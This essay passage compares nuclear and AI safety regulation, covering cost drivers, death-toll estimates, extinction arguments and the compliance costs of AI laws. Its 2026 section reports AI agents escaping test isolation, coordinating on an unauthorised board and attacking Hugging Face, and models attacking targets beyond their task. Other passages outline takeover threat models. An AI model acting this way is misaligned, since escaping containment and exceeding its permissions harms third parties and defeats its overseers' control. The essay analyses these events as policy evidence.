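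Austin Vernon, who writes about energy technology, argues that plant owners would still do much of this spending without a regulator. The best valves, for example, contain a hard cobalt alloy. Small pieces wear off, absorb neutrons inside the reactor and become dangerously radioactive, so an engineer must choose between valves that may leak and valves that may expose the staff to radiation. Any sensible owner would pay for a careful study of that choice. Vernon also notes that a nuclear plant employs about 20 times as many people as a gas plant of the same size, and doubts that the NRC is the only reason.

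Arnulf Grubler, one of the critics of the seven-country study, had blamed rising costs on complexity in his own 2010 study of France. According to Pielke, Grubler thought costs rose because each generation of reactors was larger and had more backup systems. This explanation also gives no figure for regulation, and it does not necessarily rule out regulation as a cause. A designer may add a backup system because an inspector asked for it, because the last accident was frightening, or because a larger reactor needs it.

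### Why the causes are hard to separate

Even with complete data, researchers would have trouble dividing the increase, because some causes multiply each other. Suppose that new rules double the amount of work in a plant, and that falling productivity doubles the cost of each piece of work. A plant that used to cost $1,000 per kilowatt now costs

$1,000 × 2 × 2 = $4,000

Suppose new rules and a fall in productivity each double a cost, raising it from $1,000 to $4,000. Without the rules, the cost would be $2,000, so they seem to account for $2,000 of the $3,000 increase, or two-thirds. By the same calculation, the fall in productivity also seems to account for two-thirds, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Eash-Gates and colleagues avoided this by using logarithms, which would give each cause half in this example. That is a reasonable convention, but a government can't use it to work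 out how much it would save by removing the rules.

The causes also affected each other over time. Pielke cites a count by the energy analyst Charles Komanoff, who found that the number of American regulatory guides on reactor design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. At that rate of about 17 a year, about 87 new guides would appear during a five-year construction project and about 174 during a ten-year one. Not every guide applied to every plant, but a project that fell behind because of missing tools would still have met more new rules, which could then delay it further. A researcher who saw only the final cost could attribute it to either the missing tools or the new rules.

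Nuclear construction workers were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, according to interviews that Eash-Gates and colleagues cite. In a survey at six plants, workers attributed 27 per cent of the lost time to a lack of tools and materials. This suggests that about a fifth of working hours were lost to shortages that had little to do with safety. Productivity was falling across American construction, but it fell five to six times as fast on nuclear sites.

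The most dramatic evidence against regulation comes from the Three Mile Island accident. Reactors under construction at the time and finished later had median overnight costs 2.8 times those of plants finished before the accident, and took 2.2 times as long to build. Pielke attributes the cost difference to regulators imposing changes on unfinished plants. That surely explains some of it, since productivity fell sharply between 1979 and 1980.

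But the two groups were different before the accident. If two utilities began similar plants in 1972, the one with an easy project probably finished before 1979, while the one with a troubled project was still building. The comparison therefore puts many of the slowest and most expensive projects in the later group. Projects within that group also varied widely. St. Lucie 2, in Florida, took only six years and cost about $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars.

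The industry was already in trouble by then. Koomey and colleagues note that 40 per cent of American reactor cancellations came before the accident. Electricity demand had grown by about 7 per cent a year before the oil crisis of 1973 and much more slowly afterwards, so many utilities no longer needed the plants they had ordered. Public opposition was growing too. In 1971, environmental campaigners won a court case over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, and the resulting changes to federal rules affected 88 reactors. It is hard to say whether to attribute the cost of those changes to regulation, the courts or public opinion.

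Interest made every delay more expensive. Eash-Gates and colleagues estimate that it made up about 35 per cent of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65 per cent for those begun a decade later. With that change, the final bill for each dollar of building work rises from $1.54 to $2.86, so the same plant would cost 86 per cent more. These shares look much larger than the Energy Information Administration's $600 out of $2,400, probably because that calculation removed inflation, which caused much of the period's high interest. Regulators caused some of the delays during which utilities had to pay interest, though they did not set the rates.

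### Strict rules and unstable rules

A rule costs far more to meet if regulators issue it after construction has started. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned through cables that served several safety systems, including systems meant to back each other up. The NRC responded by requiring builders to keep the cables for such systems apart.

Some invented numbers show how much the timing of such a rule could matter. Suppose that separating the cables adds $10 million to a plant that exists only on paper. Another utility has already spent $1 billion on a half-built plant and borrowed the money at 10 per cent. It has to tear out finished work and replace it for $30 million, and the job holds up the whole project for six months. Interest over that time is

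$1 billion × 10 per cent × ½ year = $50 million

The same rule makes both plants equally safe but costs one utility $10 million and the other $80 million. The second utility may also have to keep paying idle workers.

French and Korean experience fits the idea that instability caused much of the cost increase. EDF's costs were fairly steady while it repeated one design, and rose when it changed to another. South Korea chose a standard design in the 1980s and built it repeatedly. China added advanced safety features after the Fukushima accident, yet its costs stayed roughly level. Apparently a country can raise its safety standards without costs rising as they did in the United States, at least if it has experienced builders and many reactors on order.

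The experience of these countries doesn't prove that strict rules add little cost, because nobody has measured how strict each country's rules were or how often they changed. In the United States, the effect of strictness is almost impossible to separate from the effect of frequent change, because each change disrupted unfinished plants and also left a stricter standard for the next ones.

Two recent reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia are a reason to doubt that stable rules are enough to keep costs down. Congress and the NRC had reformed licensing so that a company could get approval for both construction and operation before building. The builders still had to change the design before construction to meet a new rule on aircraft impacts, but they faced far less uncertainty than builders did in the 1970s. Even so, the reactors cost about $35 billion, with an overnight cost of $7,730 per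 kilowatt in 2010 dollars.

Pielke cites a Department of Energy report that blamed unfinished engineering, late deliveries, poor-quality parts and inexperienced workers. In some categories, 40 to 80 per cent of components failed their tests and needed further work. The NRC also found that steel reinforcement in one reactor's foundation did not match the approved design, which delayed the project by about six months. The builder's mistake led to that delay, although a critic could call it regulatory.

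Regulation may still be partly responsible for the inexperience. If earlier rules helped stop American construction for thirty years, they also helped create a workforce that had never built a reactor. The second Vogtle unit was cheaper than the first, so the workers did learn. A rule's full cost may therefore include the skills an industry loses when nobody orders plants, but no study has estimated that full cost.

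### One cause, the main cause or the only cause

Regulation was one of several causes of nuclear power's high cost. Idle workers, poor management, high interest rates and weak demand also contributed, and some of these would have raised costs under any regulator. In Britain, Fingleton's 2025 nuclear review criticises the rules but also says that regulation is "not the only factor".

The evidence firmly supports the claim that safety rules were an important cause of nuclear power's cost in the United States, and that imposing them on half-built plants was particularly expensive. Regulation may even have been the main cause, but that claim depends on counting its indirect effects, such as low morale after repeated redesign, interest paid during regulatory delays and the later loss of experience. These effects are plausible and possibly very large, but the same problems also had other causes,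 and the studies give no reliable way to assign most of the cost to regulation.

The lesson for AI depends on how much of nuclear power's cost came from regulation. If regulation had been the only cause, leaving AI developers alone would be enough to avoid the nuclear industry's fate, and even modest rules would look dangerous. If it was the main cause, the warning is still serious, but legislators have to ask whether AI rules would raise costs in the same way. If it was one cause among several, strict AI rules could still be wasteful, but they would be unlikely to stop the industry unless similar causes were also present.

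Most of those other causes are weak in AI. Demand is growing quickly, and a company that has trained a model can copy it almost for free. Koomey and colleagues contrast reactors, which workers build one at a time on site, with solar panels, which factories mass-produce and which have become much cheaper. Software is more like solar panels. Data centres are more like power stations, since companies build them on site at great expense, but safety rules for models usually don't cover how data centres are built.

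Unstable rules could still hurt AI developers, who might have to abandon a training run or retrain a finished model. A rule announced before training started could require the same level of safety for less money. This suggests that AI regulators should announce requirements early and normally apply them only to models that developers have not begun to train.

A promise not to change the rules would need an exception for serious dangers. The NRC had good reason to act after the Browns Ferry fire, and without an exception, backup cables would have stayed exposed to the same fire as the main ones. Pielke proposes requiring the NRC to find a substantial hazard before it orders changes to a plant under construction. An AI regulator could use a similar test before ordering changes to an existing model.

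Exempting existing models from smaller changes would probably reduce safety less than exempting existing reactors. A reactor may run for forty years or more, whereas developers often replace their leading models within a year, so a new standard would soon cover most of what people use. Models whose files the developer has published for download are an exception. Old copies can stay in use indefinitely and the developer cannot recall them, so any rule meant to make such a model safer has to apply before its release.

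## Whether the stakes of AI and nuclear power are comparable

Safety rules may lead to deaths if they keep a useful technology off the market or if they are too weak to prevent accidents. Much of the disagreement about AI and nuclear power is over which mistake is worse. Researchers have estimated the deaths from nuclear accidents and from burning fossil fuels in place of nuclear power, and the fossil fuels have almost certainly killed more people. AI has no such record yet, and the worst outcomes that some researchers fear are far larger than any reactor accident.

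### Deaths from reactor accidents

The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was the worst accident in the history of nuclear power, but published figures for its death toll range from 43 to 93,000. The lowest figure includes only deaths that a United Nations scientific committee could firmly attribute to radiation by 2006, according to *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013). Of those 43 people, 28 were plant staff or emergency workers and 15 had thyroid cancer.

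The larger figures are predictions. Researchers estimate the doses that whole populations received and multiply them by a standard cancer risk. WHO's *Chernobyl* gives up to about 4,000 eventual deaths among emergency workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated areas. *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe* (2018), from WHO's cancer research agency, IARC, gives a range of 6,700 to 38,000 for the whole continent. The 93,000, also for Europe, is the highest of several estimates in *The Chernobyl death toll*, published by the anti-nuclear group WISE International.

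The familiar estimate that Chernobyl would eventually cause 4,000 deaths had less support than it appeared to. A United Nations press release presented it in 2005 as a new finding by more than 100 scientists, but Scientific American traced it to a 1996 paper by seven scientists.

The totals depend heavily on how many lightly exposed people researchers include. Suppose that 500 million people each received an extra 0.5 millisieverts, about ten weeks of normal background radiation in Britain. At a 5 per cent risk of death per sievert, the linear no-threshold model predicts 12,500 deaths. Nobody could distinguish these from the many millions of other cancer deaths, and the predicted deaths may never happen if the model is wrong about small doses.

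*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, cites an estimate that the precautionary evacuation at Fukushima killed 1,232 people and a projection that radiation would kill 130, though nobody had yet attributed a death directly to radiation. Supporters of strict nuclear regulation could use the evacuation deaths as evidence, since there would have been no evacuation without the accident. Critics could use them too, since a smaller evacuation might have killed fewer people.

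### Deaths from burning fossil fuels instead

Kharecha and Hansen estimated how many people would have died if fossil fuels had supplied all the world's nuclear electricity from 1971 to 2009. They assumed that coal would have replaced the reactors that ran at more than 65 per cent of their capacity and that gas would have replaced the others, so coal made up about 95 per cent of the replacement. They used European estimates of deaths per terawatt-hour: 28.67 for coal, 2.82 for gas and 0.074 for nuclear power. These cover accidents and pollution at every stage, including mining.

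A large reactor generates about 8 terawatt-hours a year. If it replaces coal, the number of deaths it prevents is

8 × (28.67 − 0.074) = about 229 a year

If it replaces gas, the answer is only about 22.

They calculated that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths worldwide. For 2000 to 2009, they estimated 76,000 prevented deaths a year, with a range of 19,000 to 300,000 because the death rate for coal could be about four times higher or lower. World Nuclear News' *Life-saving case for nuclear* puts the upper estimate for the whole period at more than 7.5 million. These figures exclude the effects of climate change and illnesses that people survive.

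They also calculated that nuclear power caused 4,900 deaths over the same period. They suspect this figure is far too high, but it is below the bottom of IARC's range for Chernobyl alone. The dispute hardly affects the comparison, because even the highest Chernobyl estimate, 93,000 deaths, is about a twentieth of the 1.84 million deaths they estimate nuclear power prevented. If coal is only a quarter as deadly as they assumed, reactors would still have prevented about five times as many deaths as that Chernobyl estimate.

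Working reactors saved these lives, but Andreessen and Crawford are mainly concerned with reactors that were never built. The same death rates would apply to those, but counting the deaths would also require estimating how many plants regulation prevented and which fuel each would have replaced. Nobody has measured regulation's share of nuclear costs, so any total for the deaths regulation caused is largely a guess.

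Japan and Germany provide more direct evidence because they shut down reactors that were already running. *Implications of energy and CO2 emission changes in Japan and Germany* (Kharecha and Sato) calculated how many deaths each country could have avoided by cutting coal instead of nuclear power after Fukushima. It used lower death rates for coal, 12 per terawatt-hour in Japan and 14 in Germany. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) used hourly data and machine learning to predict how much each German power station would have generated if the reactors had stayed open.

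| Comparison | Deaths | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Japan burned more coal and gas than before the accident, 2011–17 | 2,300 (1,150–2,990) | Kharecha and Sato |
| Japan could have cut coal instead of nuclear power, 2011–17 | up to 21,000 (10,500–27,300) | Kharecha and Sato |
| Germany could have cut coal instead of nuclear power, 2011–17 | up to 4,600 (2,300–5,980) | Kharecha and Sato |
| Germany with and without its phase-out, to 2017 | more than 1,100 a year | Jarvis and colleagues |

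The first row is the better measure of what Japan's shutdown did. Its figure is fairly low because Japan mostly replaced nuclear power with gas. The second row assumes that Japan would have used its reactors to close coal plants, which it might not have done. The shutdown also killed people by raising electricity prices. Neidell and colleagues found that people used less electricity as a result, and more of them died in cold weather. They think these deaths probably outnumbered those from the accident within four years.

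The German estimates differ as well. Kharecha and Sato's figure is about 660 deaths a year, well below 1,100. Jarvis and his co-authors first put the total cost of the phase-out at $12 billion a year. The published version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, 2022), gives a range of €3 billion to €8 billion, still mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by the pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet, estimates 24,000 deaths in all.

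Even the lower figures are strong evidence that closing a safe reactor as a precaution while coal plants keep running kills people. They are weaker evidence against strict safety standards, because they estimate the effects of Germany abandoning nuclear power altogether. An unnecessary air filter wastes money, but it leads to deaths from coal only if such expenses stop somebody from building or running a nuclear plant that would have replaced coal.

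### How bad the worst case could be

A reactor accident has physical limits. The core holds a fixed amount of radioactive material, and ordinary reactor fuel is not enriched enough to explode like a bomb. Wind and rain spread the material thinly, and it decays. Radioactive iodine loses half its strength every eight days, and the main form of caesium every thirty years. Fallout from Chernobyl, the worst accident so far, reached much of the Northern Hemisphere, but according to IARC it fell particularly on Europe. The disaster was therefore regional and did not threaten humanity as a whole.

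The spread of nuclear weapons may be one risk of nuclear power that is not limited to the scale of a reactor accident. If a civilian programme helped a country build a bomb, it could contribute to a war much worse than Chernobyl. Kharecha and Hansen did not count deaths from the spread of weapons-grade material because they could not estimate them meaningfully.

Some AI researchers fear an outcome that would be global and permanent. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) summarises the argument of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations to warn of extinction from AI. MIRI expects an AI more intelligent than people to pursue goals that conflict with human welfare and to try to gain control and resources. Such an AI might wipe out humanity on purpose or as a side effect. MIRI wants governments to coordinate internationally so they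 can halt AI development if necessary.

An AI, unlike a reactor, could also spread, because anyone with its files can copy it in seconds. A less exotic fear is that someone could use AI to design a disease, which would then spread without further use of the AI.

Whether harm is permanent matters because engineers usually make technology safer by learning from accidents, as they did after Three Mile Island. Thierer worries that precaution prevents such learning, which is a good point about most AI failures, such as a faulty diagnostic system that a hospital can correct. But nobody would be left to correct a mistake that caused extinction.

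Sceptics reply that too many things would have to go wrong for this to happen. Somebody would have to build an AI that can outplan all of humanity, its goals would have to conflict badly with ours, and its developers would have to miss the problem or be unable to stop it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, has long argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. People want power partly because of how they evolved, and engineers need not build the same desire into a machine. Reactor engineers could explain meltdowns with well-tested physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI would take over the world.

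Other critics think the argument about extinction distracts from surveillance, racial bias and the exploitation of workers. Oldenburg and Papyshev use the Distributed AI Research Institute as their example. The institute rejects both MIRI's fears and Andreessen's optimism, and wants communities that AI already harms to have the power to refuse it. Delaying the next model by a year would do little about these harms, because companies and police forces already use the systems responsible.

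These are good reasons to think extinction is unlikely, but they do not show that the probability is low enough to ignore, and published estimates are too unreliable to settle whether it is.

### What delay would cost

In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution and a former US energy official, says AI is already helping scientists find possible drugs, doctors diagnose disease and forecasters predict the weather. He says it is also speeding up materials science, mathematics and software development, and could make one-to-one tutoring widely available. He thinks AI may be the most important general-purpose technology since electricity.

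None of this gives a number of lives lost per year of delay. Kharecha and Hansen could multiply known quantities of electricity by measured death rates, but nobody knows which drugs a future model would help discover or how many would pass clinical trials. Even if a company had a promising drug a year sooner, it could also still spend most of a decade testing it.

The harm from delay also depends on what the government delays. Koonin distinguishes using AI, such as in hospitals and policing, from developing more capable models. A rule that stopped hospitals from using a good diagnostic system would harm patients straight away. A rule that postponed a new general-purpose model would leave doctors with the systems they already have, so the loss would be whatever the new model does better. Andreessen's claim that slowing AI kills people is therefore much easier to defend for a particular medical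 product than for AI in general.

### What happened in 2026

Evidence that developers can lose control of their AI systems became much stronger in 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, could attack computer systems. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

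The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In September, the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with some safeguards switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model.

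These incidents make it hard to argue that AI agents will stay within their limits merely because developers tell them to. They also weaken the sceptics' assumption that developers would quickly notice a problem. But METR thought the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, a much narrower aim than taking over the world. OpenAI also contained them once it knew what had happened.

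An event tree for an AI catastrophe might have four steps: an agent exceeds its instructions, it escapes its isolation, people fail to stop it, and a huge number of people die. The events of July are evidence about the first two steps, but they provide little evidence about the last two, which account for most of the disagreement between MIRI and its critics. The events were still serious enough to prompt several pauses in training and testing.

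### A break-even calculation

An invented example shows how small a reduction in risk might justify a delay. Suppose that delaying advanced AI by a year costs 1 million lives, because cures arrive a year later, and that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. The delay saves more lives than it costs if

reduction in probability × 8 billion > 1 million

The delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by more than 1 in 8,000, or 0.0125 percentage points. Cutting a 1 per cent risk to 0.98 per cent would be enough.

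The table assumes a starting risk of 1 per cent.

| Effect of a year's delay on the risk | Expected deaths from catastrophe | Net effect on lives |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to 0.9 per cent | 8 million fewer | 7 million saved |
| Falls to 0.99 per cent | 800,000 fewer | 200,000 lost |
| Stays at 1 per cent | no change | 1 million lost |
| Rises to 2 per cent because a less careful developer goes first | 80 million more | 81 million lost |

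The third row shows what happens if developers wait a year and learn nothing. Delay helps only if somebody uses the time to make models safer or society harder to attack.

The fourth row assumes that the less careful developer is certain to get there first. In practice, a government would have to guess how likely that is. Suppose a year of safety work would cut the careful developer's risk from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, while the other developer's risk is 2 per cent. The delay would then be worthwhile only if the chance of losing the lead is below about 8 per cent. This calculation counts the million lives as lost either way, although the rival's model might save some of them. Two people could agree about the dangers of AI and still disagree about delay because one thinks China is six months behind and the other thinks three years.

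The result also depends on the size of the catastrophe. The delay would lead to a million deaths, so if the worst case kills 10 million people, the delay has to cut its probability by 10 percentage points, which is impossible if the probability was only 1 per cent. Even for extinction, a sceptic who puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 should reject the delay, since removing the whole risk would save only an expected 800,000 lives. Someone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent could accept the delay for a much smaller reduction in risk.

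The same calculation usually gives the opposite answer for reactors. Delaying the large reactor described earlier by a year causes about 229 deaths if coal is burned instead. If the worst accident would kill 93,000 people, the delay has to reduce the probability of that accident over the plant's life by about 1 in 400 to save as many lives. A design that just meets the American standard for core damage, once in 10,000 years, has a 1 in 250 chance of core damage over 40 years. The extra year would therefore have to remove about 60 per cent of the risk, even if every damaged core caused as many deaths as the highest estimate for Chernobyl. If gas is burned instead, a reduction of about 1 in 4,200 is enough, and the delay might easily be worthwhile.

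This leaves out the cost of evacuating and cleaning up a region, which would favour more caution. But for a country that burns a lot of coal, too much caution about reactors looks like the worse mistake. For AI, too little caution could be far worse than too much, but only if extinction is a realistic possibility and the delay reduces that risk.

### Whether restraint would last

Koonin doubts that governments could hold back AI for long even if they wanted to. Campaigners could build lasting support for limits on nuclear weapons because the main use of the weapons is mass destruction. But limits on AI would also deprive people of better cancer diagnosis and higher crop yields. He expects doctors, farmers, teachers and software developers to oppose such limits, and concludes that lasting restraint is "probably unsustainable".

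Nuclear power fits this argument poorly, because it also had broad benefits and restraint lasted anyway. Almost everyone uses electricity, yet Germany closed all its reactors. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) cites a 2015 survey in which 81 per cent of Germans supported the phase-out, even though it raised electricity prices and worsened air pollution. Deschenes suggests that people could easily imagine a nuclear accident but could not connect a particular death with a particular coal plant.

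Customers also got the same electricity from other sources, so few of them noticed what they had lost. The companies that owned the reactors opposed the phase-out, but they also owned coal and gas plants, which probably softened their opposition. Jarvis and colleagues estimate that nuclear plants' yearly operating profits fell by 35 per cent, while those of plants burning hard coal rose by 64 per cent.

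Broad benefits therefore seem to protect a technology only if people would notice losing them. Millions of people would notice if a government took away the AI systems they use at work, but far fewer would miss an unreleased model or a drug it might have helped discover. Restraint on future models could last longer than Koonin expects, for much the same reason that Crawford thinks the harm from overregulation goes unnoticed.

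A delay to AI development could be abandoned once its costs become visible. Deschenes notes that South Korea paused its nuclear phase-out over concerns about energy security. AI has a similar connection to national security, and Koonin thinks governments would drop limits on its development as its military value grew. If he is right, AI is unlikely to stagnate for decades as American nuclear power did, so Andreessen's warning is exaggerated. But supporters of a delay would also have to plan for it to be short.

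Koonin also objects that authoritarian countries could secretly ignore an agreement that democracies obeyed. He argues that inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant but cannot distinguish AI training from weather forecasting on rented computers. His example is a model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The most capable models need far more computing power, and their data centres are hard to hide, so inspectors might have more success with those models than he suggests.

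He still wants American developers to document their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents for a government body, and he supports international agreements on a few narrow uses of AI. He thinks a ban on using AI to design biological weapons could attract lasting support because it would deprive people of very little.

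## What AI safety rules have cost so far

No AI developer yet works under anything like a nuclear site licence. The main laws on frontier AI require companies to publish safety documents and report serious incidents, and complying appears to cost very little compared with training a model. The most expensive restraint on AI development in 2026 was probably the decision by some developers to stop part of their own work.

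### What the laws require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Most of the duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a summary of their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. They must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger.

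The law covers catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, but it sets no limit on how likely such an event may be. Each developer chooses its own thresholds. If a company breaks its own framework, the state can fine it up to $1 million, so a company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less.

The definition of an incident is narrow too. If thieves steal a model's weights, or a developer loses control of a model, that counts as an incident only if somebody is hurt or killed. Another category covers models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. So it is unclear whether the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would count.

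New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, although WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers must register from November. The act closely resembles California's law, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a comparison of the state laws by the law firm Latham & Watkins. But New York allows only 72 hours to report most incidents and can fine a company up to $3 million for a repeated violation.

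Illinois copied most of this in a law that its governor signed in early July. From January 2027, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) bars a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. This is less than a licensing system, because the statement contains only such things as names, addresses and owners, and nobody at the state agency judges the model. From January 2028, the developer must also publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year.

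Illinois added the audit because it is hard to check whether developers keep their published promises. The law firm Akerman wrote that neither California nor New York had a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. The Illinois auditor will see unredacted documents, cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and must report material departures from the law. But a company can pass by keeping weak promises, since the auditor does not have to decide whether the model is safe enough.

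The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can demand documents, examine a model and order a company to withdraw it. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, 200 times the maximum fine for one violation in Illinois.

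### How close they come to nuclear regulation

| Rules | In force from | Approval before release or operation | Safety case | ALARP-type duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | No | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | No | No | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025; enforced from August 2026 | No | Partly, for companies that sign the Code of Practice | Duty to reduce systemic risks, but no ALARP test |
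| British nuclear sites | In force for decades | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The EU comes closest to requiring a safety case, because companies that sign its Code must explain why they consider a model's risks acceptable. But they choose the criteria themselves, and they do not need the Commission's approval to release the model.

California nearly adopted a rule a little like ALARP. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid critical harms (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*). American courts sometimes judge reasonable care by comparing the burden of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. That is similar to an ALARP test with a disproportion factor of 1, though SB 1047 would have enforced it mainly through lawsuits rather than inspectors.

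Britain, where ALARP originated, has no law specifically on frontier AI. The UK government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. British employers' general ALARP duty could in theory cover an AI developer's dangerous model, but HSE does not appear to have used it that way.

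The US federal government has moved closer to approving models, at least informally. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 under which companies may give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency will run classified tests. The order explicitly creates no licensing or approval requirement, according to Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*.

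The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this order and other federal steps since April together amount to licensing in practice, though it concedes that no single step does. The argument is plausible if companies feel unable to refuse a review, but the government has published no standard that a model must pass. A 30-day review is also short compared with nuclear reviews, since ONR spent more than four years assessing Hitachi-GE's reactor design.

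### What compliance costs

Measured figures for what California's SB 53 costs developers are hard to find. The closest substitute is the law firm Latham & Watkins' judgment that developers already prepared for the California and New York laws will need no significant new spending to comply with Illinois's for more than a year. This judgment is more believable because the firm advises companies on such laws and would gain little from making them sound easy. But the firm compared legal duties and did not calculate any developer's costs.

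The audits could be more expensive. The firm expects a shortage of qualified auditors at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence. Developers will also share the state's cost of running the scheme.

If all of this cost a company $5 million a year, that would be about 1 per cent of revenue for one just above the $500 million threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars each to produce, and count only five to ten American companies that produce them. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on development, the $5 million would add 0.5 per cent.

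Nuclear builders pay far more for compliance than AI developers do. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, cite an estimate that quality requirements account for 23 per cent of the cost of a nuclear plant's concrete and 41 per cent of the cost of its steel. If compliance took up 41 per cent of a $1 billion AI development budget, it would cost $410 million, or 82 times the invented figure of $5 million. Even if the true cost were ten times the invented figure, it would be 5 per cent of the budget, still far below the share for nuclear steel.

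Published estimates for other technology laws are often much larger, but they depend heavily on how many companies the law covers. California's government estimated the initial cost of its privacy law at about $55 billion by multiplying an assumed cost per business by a very large number of businesses, while SB 53 affects only a handful of companies.

The same mistake has appeared in the AI debate. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology regulation, claimed that the EU's AI Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. The Centre for European Policy Studies, which had helped the Commission estimate the costs, objected that this figure applied the cost of high-risk systems to AI in general. The Commission expected only 5 to 15 per cent of applications to be high-risk. Both figures concern a draft written before the EU added duties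 for general-purpose models, so they are of little use for estimating the costs to frontier developers.

Ordinary compliance work may burden small companies more. In the podcast interview *Can AI Make AI Regulation Cheaper?* (Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), Frazier said that a startup might pay outside lawyers $5,000 to update a privacy policy. He put a startup's usual spending at about $55,000 a month, so this one task would take up about 9 per cent of a month's budget. He gave no method for either number, and the revenue threshold exempts startups from most of the state AI laws. Still, his example explains why people who worry about competition care about costs that would be trivial for Google.

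Compliance costs also leave out products that companies decide not to release. O'Keefe and Frazier cite research finding that the EU's data protection law led about a third of the apps on Google's app store to leave. Crawford's fear is closer to this kind of loss than to legal fees. No similar estimate exists for frontier AI laws, and one would be hard to make because a company that cancels a model may never announce it.

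### Whether AI could make compliance cheaper

O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation, think AI itself will do much of the compliance work. An AI system could test another model, compile the results into a report, watch for security incidents and draft letters to regulators. Ohm had already predicted in *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025) that the cost of complying with most regulations would fall almost to nothing. O'Keefe and Frazier expect larger costs to remain, since AI cannot guard a building or shorten a legally required six-month wait, and some tests need people.

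One proposal is for a legislature to pass a rule now but have it take effect only once AI tools can do most of the work of complying cheaply. An example is a law against exporting a model that makes it substantially easier for a non-expert to engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect a month after the government found an automated test that cost at most $10,000 per model, missed no more than 1 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flagged no more than 1 per cent of harmless ones.

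Suppose developers test 1,000 models and 10 are dangerous. The test would catch nearly all 10, but it would also flag about 10 of the 990 harmless ones. The automated tests would cost $10,000 per model, or $10 million in total, and experts would still have to examine the roughly 20 flagged models by hand, about half of which would be harmless.

Proving the test is this accurate would be harder than paying for it. The government would need a set of models it already knew to be dangerous or harmless, and nobody can safely find out which are dangerous by letting people try to make pathogens with them. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that the necessary measurements would be difficult, and that dangerous models might arrive before the test is ready. They also warn that a malicious developer could use the test to train a model to design pathogens better.

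Rozenshtein asked whether companies would train their models to satisfy the test without making them safer. Frazier replied that this was unlikely, because the paper's proposal did not necessarily reward companies for a good result. But the paper suggests fewer inspections, or a presumption of compliance, for companies that properly use an approved tool. Either would be a reward, so the paper says such tools should resist manipulation.

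Automation would help most with the paperwork that British ministers complain about. It would help less with Hitachi-GE's filters, because someone still has to buy a filter even if a computer writes the justification for it. O'Keefe and Frazier's forecast of falling costs also assumes that the level of regulation stays the same, which Crawford doubts. A regulator might start asking for a 500-page report every week if each one cost almost nothing to produce.

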